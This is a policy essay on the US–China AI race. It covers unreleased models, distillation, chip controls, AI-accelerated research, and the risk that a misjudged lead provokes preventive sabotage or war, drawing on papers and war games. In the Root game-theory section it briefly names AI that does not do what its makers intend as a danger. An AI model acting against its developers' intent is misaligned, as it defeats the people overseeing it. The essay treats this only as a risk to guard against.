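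The true lag between American and Chinese AI depends on how far each side's best unreleased model is ahead of its best public one. If the public lag is six months, and the Americans' unreleased model is four months ahead while the Chinese one is one month ahead, the true lag is nine months. If those two leads were swapped, it would be three months.

The evidence points toward the larger gap, because there are many reports of powerful unreleased American models and few about Chinese ones. This may partly be because American employees talk to journalists much more freely. Chinese companies also have a commercial reason to publish quickly, since they attract users by offering the best open-weight model. If a Chinese company decided it no longer needed the publicity, it could start holding models back, and American testers might mistake this for a slowdown.

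American companies could also add to the error. Mills describes a debate among staff and researchers about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If companies did so, rankings of public models would show China catching up even if the real gap were widening. American voters and officials who saw only the rankings might fear losing a lead that the country still had, as they did during the missile gap. Chinese officials who suspected American companies of withholding models might be more afraid than the rankings justified.

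### What each side can learn about the other

Chinese analysts can learn a lot about American AI laboratories from public sources. 机器之心 described Anthropic's charts to Chinese readers within hours of their publication. It also reported that OpenAI had published a similar curve on 22 November that included one unreleased model. IT之家 also reported McCandlish's opinion that Anthropic trains models more efficiently than its competitors. McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure would put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, but thought the subject was too important to keep secret. Anthropic has also begun to publish how it divides its compute between different kinds of work.

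These figures are less useful than the models themselves would be. A Chinese developer could only roughly compare its pretraining loss with Anthropic's, because the loss depends on the text used to measure it. Chinese analysts cannot download the leading American models to study them, and DeepSeek had trouble accessing even a commercially available one from mainland China.

American analysts have better access to China's finished models. For its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the model, ran it on its own servers and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. Access to K3 was more limited. CAISI and its British counterpart published their first results before Moonshot was due to release the weights, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests.

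Each remaining source of evidence covers a different part of the problem. Satellite photographs can show a data center under construction, its cooling equipment and its power lines, but not which chips are inside or what they are doing. In 1961, photographs of empty ground could prove that a suspected missile base did not exist, but a photograph of a building cannot prove that a company has no better algorithm. Analysts can use records of chip sales and factory equipment to estimate an upper limit on what a country can train, provided that smuggling is small, and can check those records against the photographs.

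Only espionage or a voluntary disclosure could reveal an unreleased model's scores. Recorded Future considers it almost certain that China will continue economic espionage to advance its technology. But spies may misjudge the gap if they reach one company and miss another with a better model. They would also have to interpret any stolen scores, which may come from internal tests with no equivalent abroad.

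An American spy inside Moonshot could supply only the Chinese side of the comparison. American companies hold the information for the other side and do not share it with one another. McCandlish said that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training data, and Moonshot's staff presumably know even less about Anthropic's November model. Without spying, the US government could considerably reduce its uncertainty about the size of the lead by asking American companies for the results of their best models.

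## How long an AI lead would last

The American lead in AI has already lasted much longer than its size in months would suggest. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index from 2023 to December 2025 was American, and American companies were still ahead a year later. Yet by Epoch AI's count, Chinese developers were never more than 14 months behind. The lead has lasted because American developers kept improving their models. How much longer it lasts depends on whether Chinese developers can improve faster than American ones, which in turn depends on copying, chips and how much AI speeds up its own development.

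### The lag since 2023

In July 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 on Epoch AI's index, passing a Google model that was four months old. The best Chinese score then hardly changed for the rest of the year, while the best American score rose from 147.4 to 154.0. By mid-December no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was eight months old, so the lag had doubled since July. Chinese developers narrowed the gap in 2026. The blogger scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 scored 155.5 in July, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. In December Raschka put its successor 93 days behind by a different measure.

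Extending the trend of late 2025 would have given a steadily growing US lead, while extending the trend of the next seven months would have had China catching up in the summer of 2027. Estimates differ even on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. NDTV reports that, by the British AI Security Institute's estimates, the lag of Chinese open-weight models shrank between 2025 and 2026. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag for open-weight models rose from three months to four over roughly the same period.

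Public judgments about the lead have a poor record. In 2023 the best Chinese models trailed American models by nearly 20 percentage points on one well-known test. Scientific American reported that the American advantage in quality had disappeared by the time of Stanford's 2025 AI Index.

| Date | Judgment | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Schmidt: the United States is two to three years ahead | DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 eight months later |
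| November 2024 | Schmidt: the United States is falling behind | American models stayed ahead |
| January 2025 | Amodei: the gap will widen as American companies spend more on reasoning | It widened in late 2025, then narrowed in 2026 |
| 2025 | AI Index: the American lead in quality has disappeared | The lag was about eight months by December |

Amodei did better than the others, perhaps because he had a reason to expect a change and did not just extrapolate from the latest news. The news changes quickly. ABC News reported in mid-September 2026 that China was closing the gap, and ten weeks later Ahmed reported that China might fall further behind. American intelligence agencies have been more careful in public. Their March 2026 threat assessment, as The Cipher Brief describes it, warns that China aims to displace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030, but that warning does not predict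 whether China will succeed.

Forecasts also depend on the choice of index. scaling01 calculated that, if the trends up to July 2026 continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never on Epoch AI's. On the Epoch index, the Chinese company Z.ai was gaining 16.2 points a year, OpenAI 14.3 and Anthropic 18.1. Z.ai was therefore catching up with OpenAI by 1.9 points a year and falling behind Anthropic by the same amount. Including the model Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners, raised Anthropic's rate to 25 points a year. A small change in either side's rate can decide whether the lead ends at all.

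K3's lag of about five months measures how much earlier an American model first reached K3's level. But a government worried about a particular dangerous ability needs to know how long its rival will take to match the best current model. scaling01 estimated that K3 was still more than five points short of Mythos Preview three months after that model's release. The blogger's central forecasts had Moonshot matching Mythos Preview on 23 December 2026 and Z.ai on 31 December, nearly nine months after its release. The forecast based on the overall Chinese trend was March 2027, eleven months after release.

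### How followers catch up

A follower has the advantage of knowing what works, as Soviet scientists did once they knew an atomic bomb was possible. This may help explain why, by scaling01's measurements, the leading Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025, despite having fewer chips. But scaling01 picked the two fastest-growing Chinese companies, and notes that they may have been lucky or have trained for the kind of test the index uses.

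Distillation gives more direct help. A developer can train a weaker model to copy a stronger model's answers, or have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts. Anthropic argues in its policy paper *2028* (2026) that Chinese companies have stayed close through talent, loopholes in the chip controls and large-scale distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells the models it accuses them of copying. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much the copying helps.

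A follower that stole a model's weights would catch up with that model overnight. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI), Oscar Delaney of the research group IAPS thinks that if a trailing country can keep stealing weights, no large lead may ever develop. But Delaney adds that a country short of chips may be unable to compete even if it has the same model, because it could run fewer copies, and more slowly. In a war, the number of copies might matter as much as how capable each one is.

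Published methods and open-weight models probably do more to help weaker Chinese developers catch up with the strongest Chinese developers than to help the strongest catch up with the Americans, because American leaders keep their best weights private. In August 2025, OpenAI released an open-weight model that scored 139.6 on Epoch AI's index, and two days later it released GPT-5, which scored 150.0. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are also starting to keep their best models private, which would slow anyone who learns from those models, including other Chinese developers.

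### How a leader stays ahead

The United States tries to protect its lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But some chips still get past the restrictions. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers have brought $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia.

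China's shortage of AI chips is partly Beijing's choice. The United States has cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but The Cipher Brief reported that none had arrived because the Chinese government was steering buyers towards domestic suppliers. A forecast based on China's current supply could therefore be wrong if Beijing changed this policy.

In May 2026 Anthropic argued that stricter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but that the opportunity would not last long. Most of that range exceeds the longest lag Epoch AI has recorded since 2023. Anthropic would benefit from both policies, and it assumed that China would find no substitute for the chips. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, however, thought it was too early to say whether the Americans' heavy use of computing power would work better than a leaner Chinese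 approach, according to ChinaTechNews.

By late November some observers believed the lag had begun to grow. Ahmed argues that it could reach nine months because of export controls, Chinese chip technology that is still maturing, and the crackdown on distillation. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) also thinks Chinese companies are falling behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder. The argument is plausible, but the 93-day lag Raschka measured a week after Ahmed wrote shows no sign of growth yet. A nine-month lag would also be in line with the past, since the lag was about eight months at the end of 2025 and has been longer before. If distillation has become much harder and the lag still does not grow over the next year, copying probably mattered less than Anthropic believes.

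### When AI speeds up AI research

The strongest reason to expect a longer or larger lead is that AI now helps to build AI. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had become drastically faster since about that summer, mainly for this reason. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed two months earlier by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Delaney explains how such automation could turn a small lead into a decisive one. The first developer to automate its research would get better models, which would do better research, and so on.

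Suppose the leader gains 14 points on an index in the first year, 28 in the second and 56 in the third, at an even pace within each year. Its rival makes the same gains six months later.

| End of year | Leader's total gain | Rival's total gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 42 | 28 | 14 |
| 3 | 98 | 70 | 28 |

The rival stays six months behind while the gap in capability quadruples, so an official who followed only the lag in months would see no change. On Epoch AI's index, 28 points is about the difference between GPT-4 in June 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025.

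Faster research does not by itself make the lag longer. If each side's speed depends only on how good its own models are, the rival speeds up just as the leader did, six months later. The lag grows only if something else holds the rival back. Suppose a chip shortage makes the rival take 15 months to match every 12 months of the leader's progress. It will be nine months behind when it reaches the level the leader had after one year, and twelve months behind when it reaches the level the leader had after two.

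### What could stop the gap from growing

AI researchers still have to test their ideas, and large experiments need chips. If half the time in a research project goes to thinking and programming and half to waiting for experiments, AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would only double the speed of research. Anthropic also uses the need for chips to argue that the American lead will last, because a country with more chips can run more experiments and so discover better algorithms. Both arguments can be right, since a shortage of chips would slow research overall while giving an advantage to whichever side had more of them.

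The shortage may ease if AI learns to use chips better, for example by writing faster kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations. According to scaling01, K3 matched the best American model at writing kernels in July 2026. A rival that trails overall may therefore still be able to speed up its own research.

Returns might also diminish as the easier discoveries run out. If the leader's yearly gains in the example fell to 28 points in the fourth year and 14 in the fifth, the gap would shrink to 14 and then 7, even with the rival still six months behind. The leader's advantage would have peaked in the third year. A frontrunner that foresaw this would have a limited period in which to use its advantage, and its rival would have most to fear just before that period began. Delaney expects that chip production and algorithms can still improve a great deal, in which case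 the peak might come too late for the rival to recover. Nobody knows when the gains will start to fall, because no one has yet fully automated AI research.

Copying is a more immediate obstacle. In the example, a rival that stole the leader's model at the end of the third year would gain 28 points at once, four times what it would have gained by stealing it at the end of the first. The faster the leader advances, the more a rival gains by stealing from it. If the leader's security is poor, its lead might therefore become more fragile as it grows.

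### A lead that armed forces can use

A better model does not immediately make a country's armed forces stronger. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official, told the magazine that the Pentagon's main obstacle is turning prototypes into systems that people trust in operations. Military AI has to work with incomplete data and against deliberate deception. Much of it also depends on an internet connection that an enemy would cut.

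The country with the better model may still be second to put one into military use. If American forces needed three years to put a new model to use and Chinese forces needed two, a Chinese model developed six months after the American one would still enter service six months before it.

A government may not be able to use its country's best model. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, but its talks with the Pentagon broke down when it refused to lift restrictions on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A Chinese analyst who assumed that the American military had Anthropic's lead would have overrated the threat.

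Anthropic, by contrast, argues that a government which controls a new model could field abilities such as autonomous targeting in "weeks, not years". That seems much too fast for weapons, given the obstacles Estes describes, but it may be right for hacking, which needs no new equipment or large-scale training of troops. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025, and an attacker could look for flaws just as quickly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model at hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed ones. A frontrunner could use its lead in hacking soon after gaining it, for example to sabotage a rival's AI program.

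### What six weeks of lead are worth

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed its next model. The company put off pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to make the model's weights more secure and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from improving its models' capabilities to work such as alignment.

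Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By that count, Anthropic gave up between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead, if no other American company took its place at the front. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the loss far lower. It estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*), though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay and can use what they learn when training begins.

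Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each significantly better model for AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The table compares these measures with the training delay, using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The figures for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the rest are Lifland's.

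| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
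| 60–90-day wait for each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for each model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

A 14-day wait matters more than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model, and delaying one model delays the next. Gould and Bostock explain that even a 60-day wait does not gain a year, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These figures all come from a single forecasting model of a process that has barely begun, so the comparison between the measures is more reliable than the number of days.

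Whether the training delay was worthwhile depends on which estimate of its effect on the lead is right. Suppose theft of the new model would wipe out a six-month lead. If the delay uses up six weeks of that lead, it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of theft by at least about 23 percentage points, but if it uses up two or three days, a reduction of less than two points is enough.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had merely reached a natural break between training runs. Chinese analysts would have the same doubt and might see no reason to slow down in response.

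Leaders and forecasters also disagree about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He also thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead will last. He thinks it would therefore probably require an agreement with China. If China refused, he thinks the United States should go as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down. A frontrunner that wanted time to make its own AI safe could therefore have a reason to interfere with a rival's program even if it did not expect the rival to attack.

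## Expert assessments and war games on an attack in an AI race

Several researchers have tried to judge how likely a government is to attack a rival's AI program, and what might provoke it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) assume continued technical progress toward AGI and examine how it would affect international politics. After considering three scenarios, they conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. If war does occur, they think a state is more likely to start it to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

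### What leaders would have to believe

A later version of the paper, quoted at length by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, lists four factors that affect the risk of an attack: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes a stronger rival making extreme demands without fighting. The table applies these factors to a frontrunner that misjudges its lead.

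| What leaders weigh | If they overrate the size of the lead | If they underrate its duration |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the balance of power | They think they have more to lose | They expect to lose it sooner |
| Effectiveness of an attack | Success looks more likely | They see less time to prepare |
| Cost of an attack | Retaliation looks weaker | Little direct effect |
| Inevitability of conflict | The rival's demands look distant | The rival's demands look close |

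According to the passage Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages." The danger is greater still if they also expect the change to be rapid and whoever is first to stay ahead.

That last condition affects the two sides differently. A trailing state has most to fear from an advantage that lasts. In the strike model, a frontrunner that is sure of a lasting lead has little reason to attack, because it will stay ahead anyway. It would be tempted to attack for a lasting advantage mainly if it thought it had to disable its rival first to secure one.

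A state with a monopoly on AGI might be more likely to attack than a trailing state. One plausible reason is that it would know what AGI can do, whereas a trailing state would have to go to war over a forecast. It might also have much better tools for sabotage. But an attack to preserve a monopoly could still be less likely overall, because a state must first get one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a trailing state attacks to prevent a monopoly, and a 3% chance that a state with a monopoly attacks to preserve it. If there is only a 25% chance that any state gets a monopoly long enough to act on, the overall chance of an attack to preserve one is 0.75%, which is lower than the 1% chance of an attack to prevent one.

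With Chinese developers only months behind, a frontrunner might also wrongly believe it had a monopoly on AGI. If it then attacked, its rival might be able to hit back with an unreleased AGI model.

A war can be unlikely in any one year and still be worth worrying about, because a 1% chance each year adds up to almost 10% over a decade.

Clark concludes from the paper that teaching policymakers how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. He thinks the future of conflict over AI probably depends on whether national leaders believe in AGI. That seems too strong, since a president might be convinced that AGI would transform the world and still conclude that an attack would fail or start a nuclear war. The paper recommends making attacks less effective, for example by spreading AI development over many well-protected data centers so that no single one is essential.

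### Whether ambiguity or speed is the greater danger

Contributors to the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues directly disagree about how fast AI should advance. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long approach to AGI, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She relies on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states feel less safe. If those states cannot tell whether a new capability is for defense or attack, they assume the worst and may think it safer to strike early than to wait. Kreps cites the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through repeated crises.

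She therefore wants AI to advance quickly and where rivals can see it. She assumes moderate openness, with companies keeping their code secret but publishing test results and revealing roughly how much compute they use. She also hopes that AGI would calm crises. Governments could use it to forecast how an adversary would respond to a blockade or sanctions, and rivals whose systems gave similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other.

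Kreps's assumption about openness is the weakest part of her argument. The collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make transparency less likely, and Kreps admits that a state could end up at a disadvantage if it disclosed its progress and its rival did not. She also notes that China might see secrecy as an advantage. Without openness, a faster race would give governments less time to discover that they had misjudged a rival. Openness can also be harmful, since better intelligence in 1961 made an American first strike look more feasible.

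Fearon's essay in the same collection casts doubt on the hope about forecasting. He expects even very advanced AI to be unable to predict whether two countries will go to war in a given year, because too many hidden interactions affect the outcome. There are also no real tests of such forecasts, so a government could hardly tell whether its system's predictions were better than a human expert's or dangerously misleading.

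Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that the danger is speed, because racing already leads AI companies to neglect safety. Companies sometimes used to hold a finished model back for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did so.

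Brundage expects governments to behave similarly. He fears a "flash war," in which automated military systems on both sides respond to each other so quickly that a conflict escalates before anyone can stop it. He also fears an attack by a state that believes its rival is about to gain a capability it could not tolerate, such as a way to disable its nuclear forces. The Cold War superpowers had years to develop hotlines, arms control and a shared understanding of deterrence. In AI, Brundage says, the strategic position could change within weeks or months, so a government might feel it had to act on incomplete information.

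He wants countries to agree on minimum standards for safety and security, check one another's compliance and punish violations. The penalties he considers range from withholding chips to military threats. He acknowledges that such a threat can look much like the attack he wants to prevent, but thinks it differs because it would enforce a rule everyone knew in advance.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe raise the main difficulty with this plan in their essay. Civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to look deep inside both to know whether a state was cheating, and that access might expose a company's secrets or a military weakness. If governments slowed down and then failed to agree on inspections, they could prolong the period in which nobody knows how far ahead anyone is, which is what Kreps fears.

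The two sides could settle part of their disagreement if they agreed on how risk changes with speed. Suppose the approach to AGI takes 20 years and carries a 2% risk of war each year, for a total of about 33%. Shortening it to five years would cut the total to about 10% if the yearly risk stayed the same. If racing raised the yearly risk to nearly 8%, the total would be 33% again. In this example, Kreps's case for speed holds only if moving four times as fast raises the yearly risk by a factor of less than about four.

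They also disagree about how much time is left. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the ambiguous period will be short even if no one hurries, so there is little to gain from hurrying. If Kreps is right, there may be enough time to build the inspection system Brundage wants.

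### Whether beliefs matter more than capabilities

Karl Mueller's essay in the collection says that for a war over AI to happen, AI would have to give leaders a reason to consider using force, and they would then have to decide that force was a good idea. He thinks most writers discuss only the first condition. He also says that the pace of progress and the consequences of reaching AGI matter less to deterrence than what leaders believe about them.

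The best support for Mueller comes from the cases in which leaders were wrong. The missile gap influenced American policy although it did not exist, and American leaders went to war over an Iraqi weapons program that had ended. Mueller also cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders launched a disastrous war because they thought the alternative was worse. Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might think the same.

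But a rival's actual capabilities affect what governments believe about them. A government that tests a rival's open-weight model will usually end up with a more accurate view of it, and one that is wrong about a rival's defenses will find out when its sabotage fails. Beliefs may explain why a state attacks, but whether the attack protects its lead depends on the rival's actual program.

Mueller is fairly optimistic about deterrence, since most countries that dislike each other do not fight, and leaders tend to avoid risks they recognize as large. He sees no reason why AI should change this unless leaders believe it makes the world much more dangerous, which is a big exception. He advises the United States not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI while it is ahead, but admits that the government has much less influence on the subject than companies that want investors.

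He also acknowledges that China may not want to stop American progress. Its leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to use faster. Sabotage would then be self-defeating, because it would slow the work they hoped to copy. A Chinese government that believed it could always catch up quickly would have little reason to attack, even if it overestimated the American lead.

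According to Mueller, a state that fears an attack can discourage it by protecting its program, threatening to retaliate, or making peace more attractive to the rival. Each approach has a weakness when the attack takes few resources and is hard to trace.

Protection works partly by making an attack unlikely to succeed, but an attacker that risks almost nothing may try anyway. In the first row of the strike model's table, the frontrunner needed a chance of success above 52% to justify a strike that cost 0.25. If a cyberattack cost only 0.01, a chance of about 2% would be enough.

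Retaliation in kind may not deter a trailing state either. If both countries lose their best data center, the trailing state may think it has done well. Mueller compares this exchange to giving up a rook for the opponent's queen in chess. A threat of harsher retaliation is harder to believe, especially if the victim is unsure who attacked. Mueller adds that an attack small enough to hide may do little damage.

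Reassuring a rival can conflict with protecting one's own AI infrastructure. Under one proposal, the United States would leave its AI infrastructure open to attack so that China would know it could respond to American misbehavior. Mueller considers this difficult because the American industry is large and privately owned. Each side would also have to judge how vulnerable the other was, which is no easier than judging the size of the other's lead.

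States may attack AI facilities for reasons unrelated to a race. Mueller gives the example of a war over Taiwan, in which either side might hit the other's AI industry to weaken its economy. Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. In a wider war, the victim of such a raid could easily mistake it for an attempt to secure a lead in AI.

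### What a nuclear arsenal protects

James Fearon's case against an AI-enabled disarming strike also suggests that a trailing state with nuclear weapons has less to fear from falling behind. His essay compares a conflict between countries without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous for the United States, and this would still be true if America were much richer.

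If that is right, losing the race to AGI would not leave China or the United States open to conquest. In the strike model, both states would then have less reason to attack, because the trailing state should expect less harm from the frontrunner's success and the frontrunner should fear parity less.

Fearon also objects to how people argue about AGI. If they can assume it has any power that physics allows, they can always invent a threat that no defense could stop. He says the only rational response to such a threat would be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

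Leaders may still act on a groundless fear. Fearon recognizes this danger in a crisis, when each side worries that the other is about to fire and a small improvement in first-strike weapons could matter a great deal. He proposes making nuclear forces harder to destroy, but some countermeasures he mentions are alarming. For example, a state that no longer trusted its missiles to get through might hide small nuclear bombs in its rival's cities.

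A frontrunner could also do a good deal short of conquest. Fearon accepts that AI might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He says a state able to find every intruder in its own networks while shutting down its enemy's command systems could gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a time.

When both sides are good at hacking, however, he expects commanders to be slower to attack. Neither side can be sure that the other has not already broken into its systems, so commanders have less confidence that any complicated operation will work. A frontrunner that overrated its lead might lack this useful caution, because it would assume that its own networks were clean.

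Fearon's argument does not rule out quiet sabotage either, which a state might attempt without expecting to conquer anyone or start a nuclear war.

### When a state would have to act

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI powers restrain each other by threatening sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. For this to work, a state must know when to carry out its threat. A common objection is that nobody can say when a rival's attempt at AI dominance has begun. Other countries can detect a nuclear test, but AI improves gradually, and no particular model marks the point at which a rival becomes too dangerous.

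Definitions of AGI give little help in judging whether it has arrived. Mueller counts a system as AGI only if it can improve itself without human help. Fearon deliberately uses the term for anything from today's language models to superintelligence. Brundage mostly avoids it because people use it in so many senses. A government using Fearon's definition might conclude that AGI had arrived long before one using Mueller's did.

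Even a state that planned to attack when its rival's best model reached a certain score could be months early or late. The margin of error on Epoch AI's score for Gemini 3 Pro was about six points wide, or about five months of progress at 14 points a year. The state would know much less about an unreleased model.

Mueller points out that even when everyone can see a clear line, a rival can also move right up to it and stop, whereas a vaguer threat might have kept the rival further away. Supporters of deterrence could use this to defend ambiguity, since a developer that does not know where the limit is may be more careful. But the developer may also decide that it is never safe and start hiding its work, which would leave the other side knowing less about the size of the lead it was trying to limit.

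Some researchers would rather not depend on such threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster, not on winning the race or slowing it down. It would make its AI industry harder to disable and learn to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

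This approach does not require an accurate estimate of the lead. A spare data center is useful whether a rival is two months behind or already ahead. But the approach would do less to calm a president who believed a rival's AGI could overcome any defense, and companies would have to give up some efficiency for protection they might never need.

### Models of racing and restraint

Game theory models are simpler than real politics, but they make it easier to see which assumption produces which result. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) works through a series of these models to find what each side would most likely do and what it would gain or lose. Root finally adds dangers that accumulate as AI advances, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and AI that does not do what its makers intend. These dangers could give the rivals a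 reason to cooperate to stop dangerous systems from spreading.

Another model, from RAND, describes how states decide whether to speed up work on AGI. Each state weighs what it thinks it would gain by being first against the risks it perceives, so it could choose badly if it misjudged its rival. A frontrunner that wrongly thought it was about to lose its lead might see a large benefit in hurrying and accept dangers it would have avoided if it had known it had time.

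Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible can make an agreement to pause easier to keep. Suppose two governments each put the chance that it is possible at s. By pausing, each would lose 1 in ordinary progress but avoid an expected loss of 20 if superintelligence is possible. Both want a pause if 20s > 1, which means s is above 5%. A government that cheated would expect to lose 3 through penalties but make a net gain of 10 if superintelligence is possible. It keeps the agreement if 10s < 3, which means s is below 30%.

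A pause is therefore both worthwhile and stable if the two governments put the chance that superintelligence can be built between 5% and 30%. They see no need for a pause if their estimate is lower. If it is higher, they want one even more, but neither can trust the other to keep it because the prize for cheating is too tempting. They would then need stronger inspections or heavier penalties to keep the same agreement.

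A misjudged lead can narrow this range. A government that overrates its lead may think it would certainly reach superintelligence first if it cheated. If that belief raised its expected gain to 20, it would keep the agreement only while s was below 15%. These numbers are invented, but the conflict between wanting a pause and trusting one does not depend on their exact values.

### What players do in games

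RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of simulations in which policymakers, business leaders and academics play officials responding to crises caused by advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of these exercises that used a scenario called Two Moonshots.

The players' advice to the US government depended on how much time they thought it had to act, which depended on what they took "AGI" to mean. Players who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

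Skipping the usual procedures is troubling if the president wrongly believes that time is short. Those procedures are slow partly because they let other agencies object, as the Army and Navy did during the missile gap. A president who skipped them to save a few weeks would lose one of the few chances to discover the mistake.

The exercises do not establish that believing in a first-mover advantage made players more aggressive. Players chose their own definitions of AGI, and people who already favored forceful policies may also have been more inclined to see AGI as a decisive weapon. A better test would give every group the same crisis but tell a random half that the rival was two months behind and the rest that it was two years behind. Any consistent difference between the two halves' decisions would then come from the estimate. The organizers could also tell some groups that the estimate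 was uncertain, to see whether they waited for more evidence.

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about an AI race, governments that fell behind sometimes used force. This fits the fear that a losing side will become desperate, whereas Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly. The game cannot show which view is more realistic, because its players know that powerful AI is coming, while a real government would first have to be convinced. The players also know that nobody will die if they order a strike and that the game will end with the session.

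The designers of a war game have to decide how likely an attack is to succeed and how the victim can respond. If they make sabotage easy, players will probably use it more. Repeating the game does not remove this problem, because every session uses the same assumptions. If players used force in a quarter of the sessions, that would not mean a real crisis had a 25% chance of ending in an attack.

War games are more useful for finding out what officials would not know how to do. A team may discover that nobody is responsible for estimating how capable a rival's unreleased models are, or that it has no quick way to ask the rival whether a data center fire was an accident. Players also think of moves that analysts have missed, and a government can prepare for these without knowing how likely they are.
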